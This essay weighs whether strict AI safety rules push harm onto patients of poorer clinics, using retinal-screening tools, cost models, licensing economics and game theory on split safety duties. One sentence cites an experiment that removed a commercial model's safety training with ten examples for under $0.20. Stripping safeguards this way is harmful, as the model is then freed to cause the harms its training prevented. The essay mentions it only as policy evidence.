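# Do strict AI safety requirements shift harm onto people served by poorer organisations?

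## What safety assurance costs and how it could shift harm

Safety assurance means producing evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and having someone check that evidence. For an AI system, it usually includes accuracy tests, trials with the kind of people the system will serve, and monitoring after launch. The work is split between the provider, which builds the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it on or for people. A deployer might be a clinic, a school or a lender.

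A small organisation often pays almost as much for safety assurance as a large one, which is why some people worry about strict rules. A poor clinic that cannot afford the tool that passed the tests may use an untested one, or its patients may get no help at all. The rule would then protect people who use rich organisations but could leave people who use poor ones worse off than before. Defenders of strict rules answer that untested tools are the real danger to poor patients, and that a lower standard for poor places is unfair to the people who live there. Much of the evidence comes from health care, where regulators have asked for proof for decades and researchers routinely measure patient outcomes.

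### One eye test, two buyers

Diabetic retinopathy, the damage diabetes does to the retina, is the leading cause of blindness among working-age adults, although early treatment prevents almost all of the vision loss. People with diabetes need an eye exam every year, but even in rich countries more than half miss it (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*). Several AI systems now read a photograph of the retina and report during the same visit whether the patient needs a specialist. Suppose two hypothetical organisations want the same system, a rural clinic with 400 diabetic patients and a hospital group that would screen 20,000 people a year.

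The provider has to show that the system works. AEYE Health, whose staff helped to write the paper by Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, did this for its product AEYE-DS in three prospective studies. Operators who had never photographed a retina took one picture of each eye. Three certified readers at an independent centre graded a fuller set of professional images without seeing the AI's result, and their majority view counted as the correct diagnosis. In the first study, the system caught 93% of the patients with disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 91% of those without it (its specificity). The company also tested whether novices could follow the manual and whether repeat photographs gave the same result. It reports a total of 1,210 patients, but 317 people took part in two of the studies, so there were nearer 900 separate people.

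The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, also charges for each application. The FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* page lists a fee of $28,653 for the year from October 2026 for the common 510(k) route, which is for devices similar to one already on sale. Small companies pay $7,163. A provider pays these costs once and spreads them over every customer.

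Most providers present less evidence than AEYE did. The 510(k) route does not require prospective testing on people (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*). Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. They probably missed some trials because they relied on links in FDA summaries, but the gap is too wide for that to explain. A "vetted tool" here therefore means one that has passed the assurance required for its use, not necessarily one that has been shown to make patients healthier.

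Authorisation also does not show how well the system will work on the clinic's own patients. Awais and Rehman (2026) argue in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* that accuracy depends on both the algorithm and the site where it is used, including the site's scanners, habits and patients. Arithmetic on AEYE's figures supports this. In the first study, 12.3% of patients had the disease, and 60% of the people the system flagged had it. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same in a population where 5% had the disease, that 60% would fall to about 36%. Nearly two in three of the people the clinic referred would then travel to a specialist unnecessarily.

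The deployer also has to test a tool on its own data and population, which is called local evaluation. Awais and Rehman want every department to do this before launch, adjust the alert threshold where the rules allow, and then watch for drift when the scanners, software or patients change. They suggest a small standing team with a radiologist, an IT person, a medical physicist, a safety lead and a contact at the vendor. The American Hospital Association's *Closing the Digital Divide* (2026) advises rural hospitals to revalidate all their AI tools every year. A clinic also can't simply copy another site's settings. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026), which studies a different sort of tool, concludes that score thresholds from one hospital do not carry over to another without fresh calibration.

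### Why the bill barely shrinks with the clinic

Much of this work takes the same effort whatever the size of the organisation, and that part is the fixed compliance cost. Some of it comes from the number of patients needed to check a prediction model on new data. A common rule of thumb calls for at least 100 people with the condition and 100 without. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, treat the rule as only a starting point and prefer a calculation fitted to the model and setting, which may give a larger or smaller number. Neither method requires fewer patients because a clinic is small. If 12.3% of patients have the disease, finding 100 cases takes about 813 patients. The hospital group sees that many in a little over two weeks, but the clinic has fewer than 813 diabetic patients in total.

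The clinic could test on fewer cases and accept a less precise estimate. Judging by AEYE's percentages, its first study included 57 people with the disease, which was only enough to place the true sensitivity between 83% and 97%. The clinic would have about 49. Awais and Rehman describe a partial solution, a test set to which a department deliberately adds known cases, but a small clinic may have few old cases to add.

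The staff time an audit takes per patient also falls as the number of patients rises. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit at Stanford of two models that predict which patients may die within a year. The audit, which compared the models' output with doctors' judgements, took 115 person-hours over eight to ten months. That is 17 minutes per patient if the models are used for 400 patients, or 21 seconds if they are used for 20,000. Newer tools can take far more staff time. According to *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), 20 evaluators spent 919 hours writing and validating test cases for one AI agent that works inside the patient record.

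Costs treated as fixed may still grow with the number of sites. If accuracy depends on the site, a group with fifty sites should run about fifty checks, so its advantage is smaller than dividing a single fixed cost by its number of patients would suggest. Other costs, such as a fee per use, grow with the number of patients and affect both buyers equally per patient.

The balance of costs and benefits still tends to favour larger organisations. Ahmed, Abramoff and Lehmann (2026), in *Five-year cost-effectiveness of AI for adult diabetic eye exams*, modelled AI eye screening in a small primary care network and in a large health system. For a network willing to spend $400 per patient over five years, AI on a handheld camera was the best value only at sites that screen more than 2,282 patients. At $1,500, that threshold fell to 885. At smaller sites, it was better to send the photographs to human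 graders elsewhere. The imaginary clinic screens fewer patients than either threshold, so cost alone might lead it not to use the AI, even without a safety rule.

### Comply, use an unvetted tool, or go without

Suppose a rule requires both the provider's evidence and the deployer's checks before the clinic can use the tool. The clinic can comply, use an unvetted tool, or use no tool and leave the need unmet. An unvetted tool is one that has not passed the assurance required for that use. For example, a nurse might show the photograph to a general chatbot, or someone might install an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Displacement occurs when a rule pushes activity, and the harm that comes with it, from the regulated option to a less regulated one.

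Organisations like the clinic start from a weak position. Healthcare Dive profiled North Country HealthCare, a safety-net provider, which mainly serves poor, uninsured or remote patients. It runs 13 clinics for 55,000 people in rural Arizona, where some patients travel hours to reach a specialist. Its Wi-Fi does not always work. "We're missing even the basics," said Jennifer Cortes, one of its medical officers. US community health centres had a net margin of 1.6% in 2023. Experts who spoke to the outlet feared that such places would either miss the benefits of AI or adopt it without safeguards.

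In a 2024 survey published in 2025 by ONC, the US government's health IT office, 86% of hospitals that belong to a larger system used predictive AI, against 37% of independent ones. The shares that had checked accuracy on their own data were 76% and 41%, respectively. Only about half of the hospitals replied, and the survey does not compare places with and without a strict rule, so we cannot use it to estimate how much effect a rule would have. The differences do give reason to expect that the two kinds of hospital would respond differently to the same rule.

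### A model of where the harm goes

A simple model divides a group of people, such as everyone served by poor clinics, by what their organisation does after a strict rule takes effect. A share c is served by organisations that comply, a share s by organisations that use an unvetted tool, and a share r by organisations that go without a tool. The three shares add up to 1.

Each outcome has a harm rate, the number of people in every 10,000 who suffer some defined injury over a fixed period. Call it h_V with a vetted tool, h_U with an unvetted tool and h_0 with no tool, where h_0 allows for whatever care people manage to find elsewhere. Finally, h_L is the harm under the earlier, looser rule, averaged over whatever mix of good tools, bad tools and no tools people had then. The strict rule helps the group only if

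c·h_V + s·h_U + r·h_0 < h_L

The left side is the group's average harm under the strict rule. Researchers can estimate such rates, at least roughly. *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence screening in preventing vision loss from diabetes* (Channa, Wolf and colleagues, 2023) simulated five years of care and estimated vision loss at 1,535 per 100,000 people with AI screening and 1,625 with the usual referral to an eye specialist, a difference of nine people in every 10,000.

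Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old harm (h_L) is 20 per 10,000. Harm is 10 with a vetted tool (h_V), 40 with an unvetted tool (h_U) and 30 with no tool (h_0). Rich organisations serve 80% of people and nearly all comply, while poor ones serve the other 20% and mostly do not.

| Group | Comply (c) | Unvetted tool (s) | Go without (r) | Harm before | Harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
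| Rich (80% of people) | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 20 | 11.3 |
| Poor (20% of people) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 20 | 28 |
| Everyone | 0.82 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 20 | 14.64 |

For the poor group, the rate is 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 40 + 0.3 × 30 = 28. Most of the new harm comes from the unvetted tools, though going without a tool would cause harm on its own. If every poor organisation that used an unvetted tool used nothing instead, the group's rate would still be 24.

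In a population of a million, the rule cuts the number of injured people from 2,000 to 1,464. The number falls from 1,600 to 904 among the 800,000 people served by rich organisations, but rises from 400 to 560 among the 200,000 served by poor ones. The second group's share of all the harm rises from 20%, which matches its share of the population, to about 38%.

Whether the rule reduces total harm is therefore a separate question from where the harm falls. Here, the rule leads to 536 fewer injuries overall but 160 more at the poor clinics. Arithmetic alone cannot settle how many injuries avoided in one group would justify an extra injury in the other.

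The poor group's portion of the harm can also mislead on its own. If the group's shares are changed to 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, its rate drops from 20 to 17.5. Every group is then safer than before, but the poor group's portion of the remaining harm rises from 20% to 28% because the rich group gained more. The complaint that strict rules shift harm onto poor people holds only if their own rate rises.

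The model gives both groups the same harm rates, but a clinic with no one to monitor a vetted tool probably gets less safety from it. If a clinic pays for assurance with money meant for a nurse, that does its patients some harm, which h_V should include. The model also covers only one point in time, so it leaves out any fall in the price of vetted tools as more organisations buy them.

### What people disagree about

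Most disputes over strict requirements concern one of these quantities, and the invented numbers give a feel for how much hangs on each.

Arguments about cost concern c, the share of organisations that comply. If the poor group's organisations that don't comply are split between unvetted tools and nothing in the same proportions as in the table, the rule stops hurting the group once about 61% of its organisations comply. Pooled assurance, which one organisation carries out once or several pay for together so that many deployers can rely on it, aims to raise c without changing h_V. Tiering, which sets lighter duties for small organisations or low-risk uses, also raises c but may raise h_V as well.

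The variables s and r represent whether organisations that cannot comply turn to unvetted tools or to nothing at all. This matters only to the extent that h_U and h_0 differ, and people also disagree about that difference. Someone who thinks a free chatbot is better than a missed eye exam would put h_U below h_0, while someone who expects false reassurance to keep patients away from the doctor would put it above. The strict rule's effect also depends on how h_U compares with the harm rate under the old rule. If h_U is 20, an unvetted tool is no worse than what the clinic had before, so the poor group's rate is exactly 20 and the strict rule neither helps nor hurts that group.

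The harm that remains after vetting, h_V, gets the least attention in arguments about poor clinics. The example assumes that vetting cuts harm in half. Abulibdeh and colleagues found only three authorised AI devices with a trial that measured outcomes such as death or readmission, so most devices have no published evidence to support such a figure. If vetted tools leave harm at 18 rather than 10, the rich group's rate falls only to 18.9, the poor group's rises to 30.4, and the overall rate rises from 20 to 21.2.

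## The case that strict requirements push poorer users to unvetted tools

People who make the displacement argument believe that real poor clinics behave much like the ones in that example. Some steps in their reasoning have good evidence, but others have almost none.

### From a fixed cost to a tool nobody sees

The argument starts with the fixed cost of compliance. In the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026), Harvard law professor I. Glenn Cohen reports hearing from people at large hospital systems that properly vetting a complex new algorithm, including how staff use it, can cost $300,000 to $500,000. That is $15 to $25 per person for the hospital group that screens 20,000 people a year, and $750 to $1,250 per person for the rural clinic with 400 diabetic patients. The figure is second-hand and describes complex tools, so a retina reader might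 cost much less to vet, but the clinic would still pay fifty times as much per patient as the hospital group.

Many clinics will refuse to pay. Providers may also stop selling to small sites if each sale brings a lot of paperwork and little revenue. Something similar seems to have happened to child care centres in poorer areas when US states tightened their rules. Nearly 40% of US hospitals already run at a loss, according to the American Hospital Association, which lobbies for fewer rules. In *Will AI rules leave small hospitals behind?*, Yang (2025) warns that complex rules could widen the gap between AI "haves and have-nots" in health care. Yang runs AI at Kaiser Permanente, one of the haves. A rule that only large systems could meet might help Kaiser against smaller rivals, although simpler rules would save it money too.

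The clinic's patients still need eye exams, and its nurses still have letters to write. Most of the nurses have a phone that can open a free chatbot. When they use it for this work, they are relying on an unvetted tool, and regulators can't see how it is being used.

In *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of informal use where rules are strict. They interviewed 32 leaders at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services, whose regulators expect them to know and control every system they run. At 26 of the 27, leaders reported that staff used public AI tools without permission. Some leaders estimated that 80 or 90% of staff did so, and one admitted preparing a technical report that way. The interviews revealed no major incident and no unapproved AI in safety-critical systems. The researchers worry more that nobody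 logs what staff type in or what comes back, so investigators could not reconstruct a failure.

The study is good evidence that informal use is common under strict rules, but weak evidence that the rules cause it, because it had no comparison group of loosely regulated companies. Informal use also does not look like a habit of poor organisations, since the operators ranged from 100 employees or fewer to 5,000 or more. Staff continued it after their employers gave them approved tools, so price cannot be the only reason.

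A harmful rule can look successful if regulators don't see the use of unvetted tools. In the invented example, the poor clinics that complied had 10 injuries per 10,000 people, half the old rate. A regulator who collected reports only on vetted tools would conclude that the rule had worked, even though the true rate for everyone at poor clinics had risen from 20 to 28. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, thinks this is the normal result of AI rules based on risk categories, with harm moving to less visible actors while officials record a success. Paz bases this on the general theory of complex systems and offers no measurements.

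### Price against trust

Economists have studied a version of this problem since the 1970s, mostly to decide whether governments should license doctors, electricians and other workers. They call requirements like these minimum quality standards.

The case for a minimum standard starts with buyers who cannot judge quality. A clinic that cannot tell a well-tested tool from a badly tested one will pay the same for either. Careful providers then cannot recover the cost of testing, some leave, and the average tool gets worse. Leland showed in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979) that such markets generally decline in this way and that a minimum standard makes people better off in some of them. According to a summary on the blog Healthcare Economist, licensing helps where quality is cheap to provide. Leland also expected the standard to be too high if the profession or industry writes it. Metzger,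 in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, found the same decline but showed that a standard may not help under different assumptions about suppliers.

A standard therefore does two things. It raises the price of the cheapest legal product, and it gives buyers more reason to trust what they buy. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, worked out who gains from each effect. In the model, a provider with a good name can always cut corners, sell a bad product at the old price until buyers notice, and then leave. Honesty pays only if buyers give honest providers a premium above cost. With the letters changed to avoid a clash with the earlier model, the price of a product of quality q is

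p(q) = k(q) + d · (k(q) − k(m))

k(q) is the cost of providing quality q, m is the lowest legal quality, and d increases with the time buyers take to notice bad quality. The bracketed term is the money a cheat would save by dropping to the legal minimum. A higher minimum shrinks that saving, so honest providers need a smaller premium.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that quality q costs q² thousand dollars a year to provide and that d is 0.2. The hospital group buys quality 5. It pays $29,800 when the legal minimum is 1 and $29,200 for the same tool when the minimum is 2, so raising the minimum saves it $600. The clinic can spare only $2,000 for each extra unit of quality, so it buys the cheapest legal tool, which sells at cost. When the minimum rises, the clinic's price goes from $1,000 to $4,000. It gets one more unit of quality, worth $2,000 to it, so it is $1,000 worse off.

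Whatever the numbers, a higher standard helps buyers who would pay more for extra quality than it costs at the legal minimum, and hurts buyers who would pay less. Even the best possible standard in the model leaves some buyers unable to get a product as cheap as they would like. The saving on the premium for trusted sellers is largest when faults are hard to spot. Shapiro gives safety features as an example, and an AI tool that misses disease also fits. But the clinic paid no premium, so it gets none of the saving.

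Shapiro did not include a free chatbot, but we can add one. Suppose that having any tool is worth $3,000 to the clinic, on top of the value of quality. The vetted tool left the clinic $4,000 better off than having nothing under the old rule, and leaves it $3,000 better off under the new one. If the clinic values the chatbot at $3,500, it would have bought the vetted tool before but will now switch to the chatbot. Without the chatbot, it would still have bought the vetted tool, though it would be $1,000 worse off than before. The price effect should therefore dominate where buyers are poor and substitutes are close, because poor buyers can pay little for better quality and even a small loss will drive them to a close substitute.

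The $2,000 measures what the clinic can spare, though, and is a poor guide to what its patients could lose. A missed diagnosis is as likely to blind a poor patient as a rich one. The $1,000 loss falls on the clinic's budget, and its patients might still be safer with the better tool if someone else paid the difference.

Other work on licensing mostly agrees about who loses. Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, concluded that requiring professionals to train tends to help buyers who value quality highly at the expense of those who do not. Certification, which only tells buyers how much training a professional has, tends to do the same, so labelling AI tools would not necessarily spare the clinic. If buyers can already see how much sellers invested in training, licensing helps nobody and hurts some people. The equivalent for AI is the provider's testing,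 which a clinic usually has little means of judging.

Kleiner and Soltas (2022) measured the price and trust effects by comparing occupations that some US states license and others do not. Consumers were willing to pay more for licensed workers, which offset 80% of the rise in prices. If a price went up by $10, the average consumer valued the service $8 more and lost $2. A poorer consumer could lose more, even with the same trust in the licence. The net effect also looked better in occupations that more states license, so the average may overstate the harm from rules with wide support. Cox and Foster were more critical in their review of licensing for the Federal Trade Commission, finding that it often raises prices and that many restrictions do not seem to improve quality. *Regulation of Charlatans in High Skill Professions* presents a model which implies that a new minimum standard leaves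 people worse off overall because it shrinks the supply of skilled workers.

Strict requirements may affect software differently from dentistry or electrical work. A better dentist costs more for every patient, but a provider tests a model once and can then sell it to everybody. Economists have modelled markets in which a few firms compete on price and better quality does not raise the cost of each unit. In those models, a standard can bring the quality of the cheap product closer to that of the expensive one, which sharpens competition and leaves every buyer better off. This is a reason for optimism about requirements on providers, but it applies much less to the clinic's own local evaluation, because that cost cannot be spread over other customers.

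### Restricting the models themselves

The rule discussed so far applies to people who use a tool. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes a similar argument about rules that stop people from downloading one. The argument starts from the shortage of computing power. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the specialised chips that AI needs. Elsewhere, a public agency can usually run a small open-weight model on ordinary servers or send its data to a foreign company.

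Suppose governments restrict open-weight models and offer nothing in their place. Gomes thinks that informal use will probably spread, that countries will depend more on foreign clouds, and that demand will move to suppliers outside Western rules. Activity that auditors could partly see would move to places where they see almost nothing. The paper compares this with two other policies:

- Restriction without governed alternatives, the case just described. Users turn to informal tools, offshore providers and smuggled hardware.
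- Restriction with governed alternatives, such as monitored cloud services at a subsidised price. More activity stays where auditors can reach it, although people determined to avoid oversight still leave.
- Openness with controls in the hardware. Anyone can download the weights, and the chips that run them check and record whether users follow the rules.

Gomes prefers the hardware approach, which is also the furthest from being built. The main chip design is still a proposal, and chips already in use would run for years without it.

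The paper documents that people evade controls and have many substitutes. The US Department of Justice broke up a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. By 2025, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and free programs let people run smaller ones on ordinary computers. The research firm Gartner surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders, and 69% suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools.

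Gomes infers from this that restricting open weights would displace ordinary users too. That may be right, but the evidence doesn't test it. The smugglers were evading export controls on chips, and people who can move $160 million of hardware have little in common with a poor clinic. The library on Hugging Face grew while downloading was legal, so we can't tell from its size what a ban would do. The Gartner figure counts workplaces where leaders thought somebody had broken a ban, but without the ban, even more staff might have used the same tools openly. To test the inference, researchers would have to compare similar users with and without a restriction, or the same users before and after one.

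Gomes grants that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from models with extreme capabilities, and claims only that displacement may offset the gain. Suppliers outside Western rules may also still be subject to other rules. OpenAI has warned that even modest requirements could push AI development to countries with little oversight, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes such warnings and says the "wild west" of Chinese AI is largely a myth.

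In the clinic's case, an open-weight model is one of the unvetted tools that staff might turn to, but for Gomes it is the useful thing that poor users lose. A government that accepted both arguments would keep models downloadable and also be lenient with small deployers, leaving it few ways to catch a bad tool. Gomes's paper cites an experiment that undid a commercial model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20.

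Opponents of restricting models do not necessarily want lighter rules for clinics. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, fears that small businesses and public agencies will have to rent AI from a handful of companies. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, objected to licensing models for a similar reason and wanted governments to regulate risky uses instead. Howard lists medicine as a high-risk use, so that approach would put the regulatory burden on clinics.

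### Small hospitals and the accreditor's guidance

For hospitals, the displacement argument centres on guidance issued in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI, a clinician-led group that includes industry. The guidance asks each hospital to form an AI committee with the right expertise, test tools on its own patients before launch, and keep monitoring them for errors and bias. In *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, first published online in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2025, the law scholars Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) broadly welcome the guidance but doubt that small hospitals can follow it.

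Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. Palmieri and colleagues expect a small community hospital to buy an off-the-shelf tool and trust the vendor's assurances, because it may lack the skills and money for an independent audit. Of the hospitals that used AI, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. The guidance is not yet a condition of accreditation, which hospitals need to bill insurers. Courts could still use it to judge whether a hospital took reasonable care, which could count against a hospital that cannot comply, though they might make allowances for one with little money.

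These worries differ from the one about the nurse and the chatbot. One is that hospitals will trust the vendor and use a tool that may have good evidence behind it but that nobody has tested locally. The other is that they will go without AI. Cohen told the Harvard Gazette that the guidance, if hospitals took it seriously, would probably be infeasible for many of them, and that they would have to decide whether to adopt AI at all. Cohen finds this especially unfair because companies may train models on data from patients all over the country, many of whom would never benefit from the models.

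The 61% and 44% also date from before the guidance, when hospitals were skipping checks that the accreditor had not asked for. The figures therefore cannot show what a strict rule does, but they suggest that many hospitals would have to do a lot more to comply with one. Palmieri and colleagues object mainly to making thousands of hospitals repeat the same work. They want an authoritative body to do much of the checking once for everybody, in the way that state agencies license doctors so that each hospital need not examine them itself.

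### When displacement makes poor patients worse off

A strict rule raises harm through displacement only if staff have an acceptable substitute, enforcement is too weak to stop them using it, and the substitute is worse than what the rule took away. The table varies these assumptions for the poor clinics in the invented example, where there are 10 injuries per 10,000 people with a vetted tool, 40 with an unvetted tool, and 30 with no tool.

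| Assumption for the poor clinics | Comply | Unvetted tool | Go without | Harm before | Harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 20 | 28 |
| No usable substitute, and those clinics go without | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 | 20 | 24 |
| No usable substitute, and half of those clinics pay for the vetted tool | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 20 | 20 |
| Unvetted tool leaves only 12 injuries | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 20 | 16.8 |
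| Tools under the old rule were dangerous | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 35 | 28 |

Whether an unvetted substitute exists depends on the task. A chatbot can draft a letter well enough for most purposes, and the Australian staff evidently found such tools useful. Retinal screening, however, needs a special camera, and a clinic that cannot afford the vetted software may not have one. If there is no substitute, some clinics will go without and others will pay for the vetted software, as the clinic in the pricing example did. The rule stops hurting the group if about half of the clinics that would have used an unvetted tool pay for the vetted one instead.

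Strong enforcement has the same effect as removing the substitute. One Australian operator told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that it had no unapproved AI use because it had blocked unapproved tools early and thoroughly, although an interviewee elsewhere said that anyone who denied having any was "probably dreaming". Regulators can also pursue outsiders. According to Econlib's *Occupational Licensing*, licensing boards are usually keener to prosecute unlicensed practitioners than to discipline their own members. But unapproved chatbot use is probably harder to police than unlicensed dentistry, because a nurse can use a chatbot with only a phone, without the premises and customers an unlicensed dentist needs.

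Enforcement can also harm the patients it is meant to protect. It lowers the rate from 28 to 24 only because the example assumes that an unvetted tool is worse than none. If unvetted tools left 25 injuries per 10,000 people, the rate would be 22 without enforcement and 24 with it.

Whether a rule helps or harms patients can depend on how the substitute compares with what the rule removed. In the last row of the table, as many clinics as before turn to unvetted tools, yet their patients are safer because the rule also removed something dangerous. In the row above it, unvetted tools are good enough that displacement does little damage, but vetting then prevents only two injuries per 10,000. Free tools keep improving. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October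 2024. The price of local testing has not fallen comparably, so free tools become more tempting, though they may also become less harmful.

A clinic that could judge quality would rarely switch to a much worse tool just to save a little money. Switching to an unvetted tool is therefore most likely to cause serious harm when buyers cannot tell that it is worse than the vetted one, which is the problem the standard was meant to solve.

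## The case for one high standard for everyone

Many people who oppose lighter rules for poor organisations also point to the buyer who cannot judge a tool. The rural clinic has nobody to test a retina reader properly, and its patients are even less likely to notice a mistake. A patient who gets a false all-clear may learn of it only when their sight fails. By then it is hard to prove that the tool was at fault, and another clinic may be hours away.

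The law offers such a patient little help. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), contracts divide losses between provider and deployer but do nothing for the person harmed. If courts held poor hospitals to a lower standard, their patients would have a weaker claim than people injured in the same way at rich ones.

### What an exemption does to the market

If a regulator exempted small clinics from a testing rule that still applied to hospital groups, providers could sell a tested tool to the groups and an untested one to the clinics, the buyers least able to tell them apart. Quality in the exempt market would then tend to fall, as it did in Leland's model.

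An exemption could also make the tested tool more expensive. If testing costs $1 million and 500 buyers share the bill, each pays $2,000. If 200 small clinics leave for an untested tool, the other 300 buyers pay about $3,333 each, including any small clinics that still want the tested tool. The price rises only if the 200 clinics would otherwise have bought the tested tool. If they could not afford $2,000, exempting them costs the other buyers nothing.

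Relaxing a rule for providers can hurt small buyers too. In late 2023, US regulators required developers of certified patient-record software to disclose 31 facts about each AI tool they supply, including its training data, outside validation and maintenance schedule. In January 2026, the health department proposed dropping the requirement because nobody had shown that it was clinically useful. Craige, who runs the company Precoh, replies in The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* that the list was mainly for the hospital staff who choose and audit tools. Without it, every buyer has to investigate every tool. A hospital group can hire people for that, but a clinic with 400 diabetic patients probably can't.

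Opponents of exemptions can still support different duties for different systems. In *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, Harris (2023) rejected special treatment for open-weight models and wanted both developers and deployers to be liable for harm. But Harris also supported thresholds based on how dangerous a system is, whoever makes it, so that developers could freely release models that nobody can use for harm. Harris admitted that companies that keep their weights private would find the rules much easier to meet, so even a uniform rule can favour one kind of supplier.

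### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

Some regulators might compromise by placing a modest duty on small or downstream organisations and none on the makers of the underlying models. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others will do, to show how this can backfire.

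Their model has a developer of a general-purpose AI model and a specialist company that adapts it for one use, such as summarising doctors' notes. The specialist is closer to a medical software company than to a clinic, although a clinic that adjusts a tool and checks it on its own patients does some of the same work. They act in this order:

1. A regulator sets a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both.
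2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model to safety level x, or walks away.
4. The specialist raises the product to its final level y, or walks away. If either company walks away, both earn nothing.

In the simplest version, revenue equals y, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the developer's share of the revenue is f, the profits are

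developer: f·y − x²

specialist: (1 − f)·y − (y − x)²

If the two companies split revenue evenly, f is 0.5. With no rule, each company adds 0.25 of safety, because beyond that point extra safety costs it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's total safety is then 0.50, and each company earns 0.1875.

Suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 the product reaches without the rule. If the developer does nothing, the specialist still has to reach 0.49, and it makes just enough profit to stay. The developer collects half the revenue, 0.245, at no cost. The product is less safe than it was without the rule, because the developer has cut its effort by 0.25 and the specialist has added only 0.24. Without the rule, the developer could not have relied on the specialist to make up for its missing effort, because the specialist would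 have stopped at 0.25.

The table applies the formulas from Laufer and colleagues to several rules, always with an even split.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
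| Specialist must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The rule on the specialist backfires at any level between 0.375 and 0.50. Below that range, the developer prefers its old plan and nothing changes. Above it, the product gets safer, but the specialist makes no profit and would drop out if its costs rose at all, which for a poor deployer means going without the product.

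Duties on both companies double safety and leave both richer. The companies could not have reached this result through a promise alone, because they need the rule to be able to rely on each other. If the developer had voluntarily built to 0.50, the specialist would have added its usual 0.25 and stopped.

A real developer would also bargain for a bigger share once it knew the rule. Laufer and colleagues rework the 0.49 case with a split that maximises the companies' joint profit. The product still ends at 0.49, but each company adds 0.245, and the developer takes about 88% of the revenue, leaving the specialist with no profit. They prove that if costs rise with the square of effort, every split that gives both companies a share has some weak rule on the specialist that backfires. They also found backfiring in simulations where companies invest in performance as well as safety.

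The result depends on buyers paying more for a safer product. If the buyers are clinics that cannot judge safety, the companies may add little without a rule, and even a weak minimum would then help. The model also assumes a unit of safety has the same effect whoever adds it. Laufer's example in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* gives a reason to doubt this, because the medical software company cannot easily find flaws it inherited from the base model. A shift of effort downstream could therefore do more damage than it does in the model. Laufer adds that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

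In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) found that safety requirements did not backfire in a model where several competing firms use one provider's AI. A safety minimum below what the firms would have done anyway changes nothing, and a higher one makes the product safer. Tsoy attributes the different result to the earlier model's simplified costs and its lack of direct competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. Tsoy's provider invests before it negotiates its fee, so underinvesting weakens its bargaining position, whereas the developer in the earlier model has already secured its share when it invests.

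Tsoy also found that a very strict rule could make firms refuse the AI or drive the provider out of the market. But all the firms in that model are identical, so it cannot predict whether poorer firms would refuse first. Neither model includes both a rich deployer and a poor one.

Both models still give a reason to keep duties on the provider, whose work benefits everyone downstream. Liability law follows similar logic. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that when several parties can each reduce a harm, holding only some of them liable encourages the others to do too little. US policy on clinical AI may be moving towards the arrangement that Laufer and colleagues warn about, since the Joint Commission advises hospitals to check their tools while the health department proposes to ask less of developers. The FDA still requires evidence from the makers of medical devices,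 but many clinical tools fall outside its authority.

The argument for one high standard is much stronger for the tool than for the clinic. Lighter local evaluation at small clinics need not backfire if the tool's provider still has to meet a high standard.

### Placebos for pregnant women with HIV

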